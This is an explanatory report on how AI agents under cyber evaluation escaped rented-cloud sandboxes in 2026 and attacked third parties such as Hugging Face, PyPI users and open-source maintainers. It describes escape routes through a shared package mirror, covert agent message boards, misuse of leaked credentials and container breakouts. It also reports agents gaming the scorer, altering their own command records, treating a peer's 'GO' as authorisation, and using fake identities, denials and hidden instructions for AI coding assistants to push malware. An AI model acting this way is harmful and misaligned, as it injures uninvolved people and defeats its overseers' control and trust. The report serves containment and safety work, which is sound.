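# Protecting third parties when AI agents are tested on shared commercial cloud

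## What can an agent test on a rented cloud put at risk, and for whom?

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI agent can find and exploit security weaknesses in computer systems. The agent is a language model with access to tools. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, often for hours without human intervention. Before releasing a model, developers run these tests to learn what safeguards it will need. Government institutes and independent evaluators also run them. The agent works inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to confine it, and many sandboxes run on machines that the evaluator rents from a commercial cloud. In 2026, several tests reached the real systems of third parties, meaning people and organisations who had not agreed to take part.

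### Testing without safeguards

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network, by any method, to fetch a hidden piece of text called the flag. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower test, with 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux operating system. Each task supplies the vulnerable software and an input that triggers the flaw, and the agent has to turn these into a working attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses cyber ranges, which its *Incident Report* (2026) describes as controlled, simulated networks that mimic real ones.

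Commercial models normally refuse or fail at much of this work because developers release them with classifiers, which are filters that read the model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited activity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists malware development and exploit writing among the activities its classifiers block. A test with the filters on mostly measures the filters, and shows very little about what the model could do for an attacker who had found a way past them. Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filters off and on. With them off, the agent solved 120 of the 898 tasks. With them on, the filters stopped it before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it never got beyond exploring its environment.

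Switching off the filters leaves some protection in place. The access programmes that Wang and colleagues used did not change the refusals a model learns in training, and GPT-5.4 still declined 36 times. But evaluators often leave out other protections that customers get. In its 2026 technical report on one of that year's incidents, OpenAI writes that its test agents also ran without the released product's standing instructions and without the second model that reviews risky commands. OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that restoring the product's instructions and its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the test to under one percent of its earlier level. The experiments changed both together, so they don't show which mattered, but they suggest that evaluators could restore clear boundaries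 while leaving the filters off, and still measure most of what they want to.

Anthropic runs its own tests without the filters for the same reason as everyone else, but says this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

### Why the tests run on rented machines

Nobody runs ExploitGym on a single computer, because its 898 tasks would take too long one after another. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took 102 minutes per task on average, which adds up to about 64 days. Run in parallel, with the two-hour limit that Wang and colleagues set, the tasks can be finished in an afternoon. Evaluators repeat the full set for each new model and each setting. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs from its cyber evaluations for cases in which a model could have reached the internet. Single runs can also be long. In its September 2026 assessment of the runs that attacked real systems,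 Anthropic estimated that each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The best figures on scale come from services that mainly train agents, though similar infrastructure is used for evaluation. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe a platform at the Chinese developer DeepSeek on which one job may request some 32,000 sandboxes and about 380,000 run at once. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, report on a service at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. Demand is also very uneven. In one campaign on the Amazon service, requests for new sandboxes averaged 1.8 a second and peaked at 132.

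Renting suits a load like that. Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, define a cloud as a shared pool of computing resources that customers can take up and release quickly, with little involvement from the provider. Customers usually pay by use, and they need little equipment of their own. *Orchard* (2026), which describes a framework for training agents, reports a stress test that ran 1,000 sandboxes in parallel on ordinary rented cloud machines. Larger users can outgrow a single provider. The sandbox service in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) needed capacity from several locations and providers. Independent evaluators also rent cloud capacity. According to AISI's announcement of an engineering playbook, METR, one of the best known evaluators, has used AISI's open-source software to build a cloud platform for its tests.

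### The layers of a shared cloud

A cloud is cheap and elastic because its customers, called tenants, share hardware. The provider reassigns that hardware among them as their demand changes. The table lists, from the bottom up, the layers between the hardware and an agent's sandbox in the common case where the evaluator rents virtual machines.

| Layer | What it is | Who secures it |
|---|---|---|
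| Hardware | Physical servers, storage and cables in the provider's buildings | Provider |
| Hypervisor | Software that divides a physical server into virtual machines and keeps them apart | Provider |
| Virtual machine (VM) | A simulated computer with its own kernel | Customer, for everything inside it |
| Kernel | The core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices for all programs on the machine | Customer, inside the VM |
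| Container | An isolated group of processes that shares the kernel of its host | Customer |
| Control plane | The interfaces through which customers create and change machines, networks and permissions | Provider runs them; customer decides who may use them |
| Identity and access management (IAM) | The rules that decide which identity may do what | Provider enforces the rules; customer writes them |
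| Network | The connections between machines and to the internet, with firewalls that permit or block traffic | Provider runs the equipment; customer sets the firewall rules |

The difference between a container and a virtual machine matters most for a test. All containers on a machine share one kernel, and a serious flaw in that kernel can expose all of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel must still get past the hypervisor to escape. A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with few simulated devices, often used for a single workload. The meaning of "host" depends on the level. A container's host is often itself a rented virtual machine, whose own host is a physical server belonging to the provider.

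The *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, makes the company responsible for security "of" the cloud, from the host operating system and the virtualisation layer down to the buildings. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers the operating system inside each virtual machine, including its updates, the applications and the firewall settings. AWS takes on more when the customer rents a finished service instead of a bare machine. For its S3 storage service, AWS's *Shared responsibility* assigns the operating system and the platform to AWS and leaves the customer with the data and the permissions. AWS patches services that many tenants share without any action from them, but the customer has to help schedule updates for managed services with a single tenant.

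Under this division of responsibility, the evaluator has to secure nearly the whole sandbox in an agent test. Even if the provider does everything it has promised, the agent can still escape through a firewall rule that the evaluator got wrong. The division also assigns work only to the provider and the evaluator, while most of the people an escaped agent might harm are third parties.

### Who is within reach

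Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything an intruder can read, change or damage after compromising a component. On a shared cloud, the blast radius can include four groups of third parties.

The third parties closest to the test are the cloud's other tenants. According to Mell and Grance, a cloud customer generally has no control over, or knowledge of, the exact location of the resources it uses. The evaluator therefore can't warn the tenants that share its hardware, and they have no way of knowing that someone is testing an agent's ability to break into systems. The provider is also a third party unless it has agreed to the test. Damage to its control plane could spread to many customers at once.

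Suppliers of shared software and services are easier to overlook. A test may use a public package registry, a code-hosting site, or a commercial product that the evaluator has installed on its own machines. An agent can misuse an account at such a supplier or find a zero-day in its product (a vulnerability unknown to the maker when someone exploits it), and every other user's systems then have the same flaw. The last group is strangers on the internet, from companies with weak passwords to volunteers who maintain free software. A contractor that builds the test for a developer is in none of these groups because it has agreed to take part.

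### Four ways out of a small test

An invented example shows how an agent could reach third parties. An evaluator rents ten virtual machines and runs forty containers on each, half for agents and half for the targets they must break into. The containers have no internet access. Agents get tools from a package mirror, an internal server that fetches and stores public software packages. Each virtual machine uses an IAM identity to load tasks from the provider's storage service and save results there. A firewall blocks all other traffic leaving the test environment.

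The language model runs outside the sandbox. In AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, and in this example, a controller that is also outside the sandbox takes the model's requests and sends commands in. An escape in this sense lets the model's commands take effect on more machines, while the model stays where it was.

The first way an agent can escape is through the host, by exploiting a flaw in the shared kernel and taking over the virtual machine. This exposes forty containers instead of one, but everything in them still belongs to the evaluator. Other tenants are in danger only if the agent also breaks the hypervisor. The number of containers exposed can be much larger than forty, because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model (74–91% of a sandbox's life in the traces that Yan and colleagues sampled) and operators pack them tightly. Huang and colleagues fit up to 3,200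 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. They recommend microVMs for security tasks, although these use more memory. The neighbouring workloads can also belong to other teams in the same company. The Amazon service runs its sandboxes on a cluster with the company's other workloads, and Yan and colleagues write that they "do not claim protection against a malicious co-tenant".

An agent could also put others at risk through the provider's shared services. The storage service in the example holds many customers' data, and a flaw in the software that separates them could expose other customers or the provider's own systems, even if the agent never leaves its virtual machine. The evaluator cannot see or repair such a flaw and can only choose which of the provider's services the sandbox can reach.

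An agent with credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity, can cause harm without exploiting a software flaw. For example, if the evaluator gives the virtual machines an identity that can also change firewall rules, an agent that gets hold of it can send the control plane an authorized request to open the sandbox. The harm falls first on the evaluator's own cloud account. If the agent obtains a key to an outside service, it can also harm the supplier and its users. Once online, it may find keys that strangers have published by mistake.

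The last source of risk is the network. The simplest failure is an open path that everyone believed was closed, which exposes strangers directly. A subtler one is transitive egress, in which the agent reaches the outside through a permitted service that itself has outside access. The package mirror, for example, has to contact public registries. If an agent can make it fetch something else, the agent has a connection to the internet even though every firewall rule is correct. That puts strangers at risk, as well as the suppliers whose registries the mirror uses. An air gap, the absence of any network path to the outside, would prevent this, but the mirror could then no longer fetch new packages.

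AISI's protocol for choosing a sandbox sorts isolation by the tools the agent may use, the host and the network. On a rented cloud, the provider and the credentials need separate attention because either can undermine a secure host and firewall. An agent can also combine escape routes. In the example, an agent that took over a virtual machine through its kernel could obtain the machine's identity and use it to open network access, so a weakness that seemed to endanger only the evaluator would affect a third party.

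### How an agent differs from other untrusted code

Cloud providers and malware researchers have long run code they don't trust. AISI calls this a mature problem in software engineering but says agents make it harder, because the evaluator can't easily predict which tools an agent will need, how skilled it will be, or whether it will pursue goals nobody gave it. An ordinary malicious program comes with fixed methods and fails if they don't work in the sandbox, while an agent can read the error message and try something else.

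In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured the flag in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it used a different vulnerability from the one assigned. Some agents decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for new ones. Wang and colleagues did not count these captures as successes, but they regard them as an important sign of capability. Operators want an agent that finds routes they had not thought of, and such an agent may also find a way out of the sandbox. Anthropic says that cyber evaluations select for persistence and for creativity in working around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. With that many runs, an escape that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts is likely enough to plan for.

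In some tests, escape is the task. In SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark published by AISI, agents try to break out of a container, so each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine.

These risks exist even when the model isn't hostile. In the runs that attacked real organisations, Anthropic's September assessment found recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to finish the task, but no goals beyond the assigned exercise. Harder tasks seem to make models more reckless. OpenAI reports that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and turned more often to forbidden methods the longer they worked. It also reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model in its internal tests. Some of those may be impossible. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm, before a run begins, that every challenge has a solution inside the sandbox.

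## How did OpenAI's test agents get from a sandbox into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' sandbox had no direct connection to the internet. They got out through its package mirror, then reached Hugging Face using passwords and keys that had leaked onto the public internet.

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of the incident on 27 July, and Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI published a detailed technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study of the agents' messages and reasoning.

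### The sandbox and its mirror

OpenAI gave each run its own container, with a command line, Python and a way to install packages. It controlled network traffic separately, outside the container, so that an agent with full use of its container would still be offline. Depending on the task, some runs were meant to have no internet access, while others could read web pages through a cache that OpenAI managed centrally.

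OpenAI ran the package mirror on its own infrastructure using Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. It expected this to be safer and more reliable than letting the containers contact public registries directly.

But the mirror had internet access, and many runs shared it. OpenAI had also given the agents the same credentials for it, so two agents in separate containers, with no network path between them, could still read and write in the same place. According to Wijk and colleagues, Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to separate its users' activity, so an agent could see which packages others were fetching even before any of them tried to communicate.

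### Messages in May, internet access two weeks later

The events that led to the attack began in training two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it couldn't open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent worked on it for a long time and tried to make the mirror fetch the documents. The attempt failed but left a file in the mirror.

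Four days later, another agent was missing a file of protein data. It reasoned that agents elsewhere might have the file and left a note in the mirror asking them to upload it. By 13 May, other agents had found notes like this and were adding their own. The agents used the credentials OpenAI had issued to them, so the separation between runs had failed without anyone needing to exploit a vulnerability.

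On 26 May, agents breached the boundary with the internet. They found a flaw that let them make the mirror send requests to outside addresses of their choice, a case of transitive egress, and shared the method through their notes. That same day, some agents in an unrelated workload also got online through the web cache, found six leaked Hugging Face keys and used Hugging Face's own site to host a relay for their traffic. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this second incident with the later intrusion, but its agents were misusing other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before Hugging Face was hacked.

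An internal OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the people who led the response to the next failure did not understand the significance of the message board.

That failure was in the mirror's own access control. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation exploited a flaw in how the mirror renewed credentials and gained administrator access to it. Over the following week, they ran their own code on it.

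### The rebuild

The agents used the mirror so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. Responders found an administrator-level compromise, took the mirror offline and brought up a rebuilt one early on 6 July. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. The responders also removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions, limited the requests agents could make and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

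At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt mirror came online, agents reached a public website that tracks software bugs. OpenAI had closed the holes it knew about, but the mirror still took requests from agents and still had internet access, so the agents needed only one more flaw to reach the internet. That day they also restored the message board, this time by creating folders in the mirror and using the folder names as messages. They could do this with only the permissions needed to install packages.

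On 9 July, two agents separately broke out of their containers and gained root access (full administrative control) on the virtual machines hosting them. The second tried to connect to the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it, and it then went through the mirror instead. Other agents had already been online for a day, so the container breakouts were probably not essential to the escape from the sandbox.

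The security engineer Marius Horatau blames the design in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026). OpenAI had isolated the agents from each other but given them all access to one component with a network connection, which he calls a classic failure of segregation. OpenAI puts more weight on the zero-days its agents discovered, and says its controls balanced security and usefulness as it understood the threat at the time. Getting online took real skill, but the agents needed none of those zero-days to exchange messages, and repairing the known flaws kept them offline for less than two days. Both facts support Horatau's view. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment.

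### Into Hugging Face

Sending every request through the mirror was awkward, and the agents soon found a better base. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running an application that anyone could use without logging in. The application was for CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. On 9 July agents took over the customer's container, which gave them a machine with open internet access where they could run any code. Modal says its own platform and isolation were not compromised.

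OpenAI puts the first code execution in the container at 08:30 UTC on 9 July, while Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, based on logs from the same container, begins at 02:28. The companies may be dating different events, since Hugging Face's record also includes submissions to the CyberGym application.

Later on 9 July, agents found a leaked password or key for an account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". They used the account to store stolen credentials and attack files. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The credentials belonged to ordinary users and let the agents upload files. Hugging Face's login system could not distinguish the agents from the accounts' owners.

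The agents then crossed the boundary between the data that users upload and the servers that process it. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Hugging Face production server opened a dataset that an agent had built to extract secrets from the server's configuration, and returned those secrets. At 16:07 an agent used a second flaw to run a command on one of these servers, which Hugging Face calls workers. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

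From there the attack spread quickly, largely because the agents found credentials inside. In under 13 hours, they went from one worker to administrative or host-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together). On 12 July they joined Hugging Face's private network, and by early 13 July they had downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change, but the proposal was closed and the change didn't reach any released software.

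Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, including 7,677 on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The true total is probably higher, because Hugging Face worked from logs on the hijacked Modal container and its own platform, while the agents also had a route through the mirror. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded one private 731 MB file by both routes.

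The attack had mostly subsided by the time Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators think an outside process killed them but don't know why. The damage is therefore weak evidence of how far the agents could have gone.

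When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that the attacker was an AI system but not whose. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. It learned that the agents were its own only because they had turned back to its research systems, where they became administrators of a cluster on 19 July and set off an alarm. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

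### What third parties lost

The table lists the third parties named or described in the public accounts.

| Third party | What the agents did | Known loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran code on 41 production workers and gained root access on at least one machine | Four private code repositories, production credentials and limited internal data |
| Owners of data on Hugging Face | Read and copied private datasets, mostly in search of benchmark material | Confidentiality of five datasets, by Hugging Face's count |
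| Hugging Face users with leaked keys | Used their accounts to upload files and request data | Control over what the accounts did |
| The Modal customer running CyberGym | Took over its container and attacked Hugging Face from there | Control of the container, which also gave access to email credentials |
| Modal | Used a customer's container on its platform | None reported |
| A user of Organization 1 | Used the account as a store from 9 to 13 July and altered an existing repository | Control of the account |
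| Organization 1 | Used its service through that account | None found |
| JFrog | Exploited zero-days in OpenAI's copy of its product | No breach reported, but urgent repairs to a product with many other users |
| Operators of public web tools, such as paste and screenshot services | Passed requests and results through them | None reported |

The list may be incomplete. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI had reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. The technical report describes the Organization 1 account as the most notable case but does not identify the platform.

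The two companies' accounts of what customer data the agents accessed are hard to match. Hugging Face says the agents accessed the content of five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, along with some operational records of search queries. It says no other customer-facing datasets were affected. OpenAI doesn't give a total. It describes several separate thefts, including those of ten protected rows from a model-evaluation dataset and a small part of a private dataset, which an agent copied into a public one. It also reports that an agent used a public dataset repository to store private data, but doesn't say whose repository it was. Some or all of the datasets OpenAI describes may be among Hugging Face's five.

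Nobody has reported that the agents destroyed data at Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Even so, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to change their access tokens. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of attack code. OpenAI had switched off such filters for the agents that carried out the attack. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 instead, a model it could run on its own machines.

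Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for the fixed version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Other companies running Artifactory may have been exposed to the same flaws, and no fix was available while OpenAI's agents were exploiting them. JFrog has since released one, so those companies are safer now.

### Why the agents did it

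Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. OpenAI's technical report also says they were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, reached the somewhat different conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved are 22% of the set, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. Impossibility may not fully explain this, because agents also joined the board more often the longer they reasoned, and hard tasks take more reasoning. A hopeless task also didn't lead every agent to the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in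 these experiments, and about 1,200 used it.

Within four hours, the agents on the board had a way to cheat on every task, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had worked out from public material how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the answer without attacking anything. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether they had used the assigned vulnerability. But the ExploitGym paper describes such a check, and the agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to carry it out. Agents that already had the right answer spent days looking for ways to disguise how they had got it, and some altered the records of their own commands.

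In this search, the agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold records of other agents' attempts, which could contain clues to the scorer. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels closely and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, so Hugging Face's inference was at least partly right. Some agents had no clear idea what they would find and just hoped it would be useful.

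Hugging Face's summary describes a single agent, but Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 that took part in the attack, out of the 1,200 that had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board. About 95% were instances of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. The agents divided up the work, handed over their notes when their time ran out and sometimes ruined their own chances at a task to gather information for the others. After one agent showed that secrets could be extracted from Hugging Face's servers, over 90% of the 533 agents then established on the board joined the attack.

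Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that stopped because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face. A fellow agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped treated this as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part. The agents also rejected a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access, because they considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), but they still went on to break into Hugging Face. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

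The numbers of agents and messages in these findings are more reliable than the account of motives. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

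OpenAI itself looked into how the models came to behave this way, which the investigation did not cover. It found that probing of off-limits infrastructure had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that in some cases training had rewarded it. For example, one agent had to change the time shown on a social media post but had no tool to do it. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. The research model was also in training while agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI thinks that rewards for improvised communication during training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July.

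## What happened when the test network was open to the internet?

OpenAI's agents had to break into a package mirror before they could reach Hugging Face. In the other incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, the test network was already connected to the internet. The connection was intentional at AISI but accidental at Irregular, a security company that tests models for several leading developers, where models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta used it to attack real organisations.

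### Open by mistake at Irregular

Anthropic began searching its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from across the company and found no other case as serious.

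OpenAI (2026) reported a similar incident at Irregular on 4 August, and Meta confirmed one the next day.

| Model | What the prompt told it about the network | Whom it reached | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Simulation, no internet access | The owner of an unrelated machine | Gained administrator access, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information |
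| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Simulation, no internet access | A real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and several hundred database rows; in one run, also deleted a user account and copied chat histories |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulation, no internet access | PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 systems that installed a package from it | Ran malicious code on the 15 systems and entered a security company's live database |
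| Unreleased Anthropic research model | Simulation, no internet access | A company with a machine near the target's network address | Downloaded files and installed a remote-control script |
| OpenAI model, not named | No internet access | A real website with the fictional target's domain name | Exploited the site, then used credentials to operate it |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Not public | An unnamed company | Exploited a vulnerability; reportedly changed internal systems |

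The Meta case is the least documented. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The report that the model changed the hacked company's internal systems comes from one unnamed person cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Press reports identify the model as Muse Spark 1.1, but AI Incident Database's *Meta AI Model Reportedly Exploited Security Vulnerability in Real Third-Party Service* (2026) notes that Meta had not confirmed the version. Meta promised a "full retrospective", according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026). The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta on 7 August to ask about its sandboxing and who authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

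The agents got online in at least three ways, though the companies all describe a misconfiguration. The container in the Opus 4.7 exercise had a direct connection. Mythos 5 found credentials inside its exercise that gave it internet access. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 went through the machines they were told to attack, which could reach the internet. This is a form of transitive egress, and an evaluator who tested only the agent's own container would have missed it.

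In these last two incidents, the agents had also lost their assigned target. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It tried to abort because the task was now impossible, but the command for ending the task didn't work because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. It tried to abort seven more times during the run.

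Both models ended up attacking machines outside the exercise. Opus 4.6 briefly considered that the machines it had found might be random cloud machines with no part in the exercise, but continued anyway. The research model scanned the addresses around its lost target and assumed the live machines there were other contestants' targets. It eventually noticed that the machine it had broken into was in a cloud account unrelated to the challenge. The victims were therefore probably other cloud customers, possibly of the same provider. If so, the agents reached other tenants over the internet by trying nearby addresses, without attacking the hypervisor.

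### Two invented names

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the Opus 4.7 exercise as a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the fictional company and checked whether anyone was using it, but they missed a little-known website with that name as its domain. The instructions gave the agent both the name and the internal addresses where it would find the simulated company.

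Most agents stayed at those addresses. A few searched for the name after getting stuck, often hundreds of turns into the run. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target before it found the real company. The real site was easy to break into because it lacked several common security measures.

Irregular says that models from more than one customer attacked this domain. Opus 4.7 found user accounts there with names like "ctf" (for capture the flag), which Anthropic suspects other AI agents left. One small company may therefore have been the victim in several of the incidents. Counting incidents can overstate the number of organisations affected. It also understates how often this company was attacked.

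In the Mythos 5 exercise, a document in the simulated company told new developers to install a Python package from PyPI, but the package's name was invented and no such package existed. PyPI lets anyone register an unused name, and Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the simulated company to install it. Anthropic isn't sure whether this was the intended solution, but it would have been a valid one in a sealed network with an imitation registry.

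To publish on the real PyPI, Mythos 5 needed an email address, and most email providers required a phone number. It tried to pay for a number with credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. It then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One of them leaked the credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into a live database.

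Neither name would have done any harm on a closed network. On an open one, the package name was more dangerous, because a malicious package exposes anyone who installs it and nobody can list those people in advance. A shared domain name exposes the domain's owner, whom the evaluator can at least look for beforehand. In this case, the first people to install the package were apparently professionals who expected malware.

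### Open on purpose at AISI

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old cyber range with a new one. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. It did not include rules for what the agents could do on the internet.

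AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of the runs, which took place between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

The worst run lasted about 34 hours. Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for words related to its task and found an open-source project that it seems to have wrongly associated with the range. It proposed a change containing malicious code. To get the change accepted, it emailed both maintainers under false names and hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report. After someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. AISI's technical report shows that the agent also thanked the second account for its help. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the model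 telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair."

A human maintainer refused the change. AISI says that the serious attempts all failed and that it has found no real-world harm, though several attempts came close to causing harm and preventing it depended on people being alert. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access. If that person had run it on an ordinary computer, they would probably have been harmed.

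The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run and show agents from different developers building on each other's work. An agent running Mythos 5 had left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for using the accounts it had created. GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public and used it while looking for a way into the range. It also opened accounts with outside network services. In its second action, it took a server in its own test environment that carried attack code meant for the range and exposed it to the internet. The setup didn't work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. At OpenAI, the agents had exchanged messages through an internal mirror. Agents with open internet access can do the same through any public website that accepts text, even if their machines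 are separated.

AISI ran all of these agents inside virtual machines, which kept them away from its other systems. No agent tried to break out, so the incident provides no evidence of how strong the virtual machines were. Nothing comparable protected strangers on the internet from the agents. Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote about AISI's technical report, was most surprised by this absence of network controls. AISI says it uses detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges.

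A test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, falls between the accidental and the deliberate cases. Frontier Security, a US testing firm, had blocked most of the internet but left GitHub reachable for package maintenance. The model downloaded the public repository of the benchmark it was taking and read the answers, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. This spoiled the test, but as far as is known the model attacked nobody. Even a single permitted site can give a model access to far more than the evaluator intended.

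### How often it happened

In Anthropic's first count, agents went astray in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At AISI, they did so in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Comparing the two rates means very little, even though AISI's is nearly 2,000 times as high.

Every AISI run had an open internet connection. Anthropic's total covers many different cyber evaluations in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, but Anthropic doesn't say how many actually had access. Anthropic counted runs that gained unauthorised access to somebody's real systems, whereas AISI counted any action outside the scope of the test, such as opening an account with an outside service. Most of AISI's ten runs would therefore probably not qualify under Anthropic's definition.

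The mix of models and tasks also matters. Mythos 5 accounted for over a third of AISI's runs, and some of those runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to think it could not solve the task within the rules. The runs were also not independent of each other. In four of Anthropic's six runs, agents attacked the same company through the same exercise, and some of AISI's agents used what earlier agents had left on GitHub.

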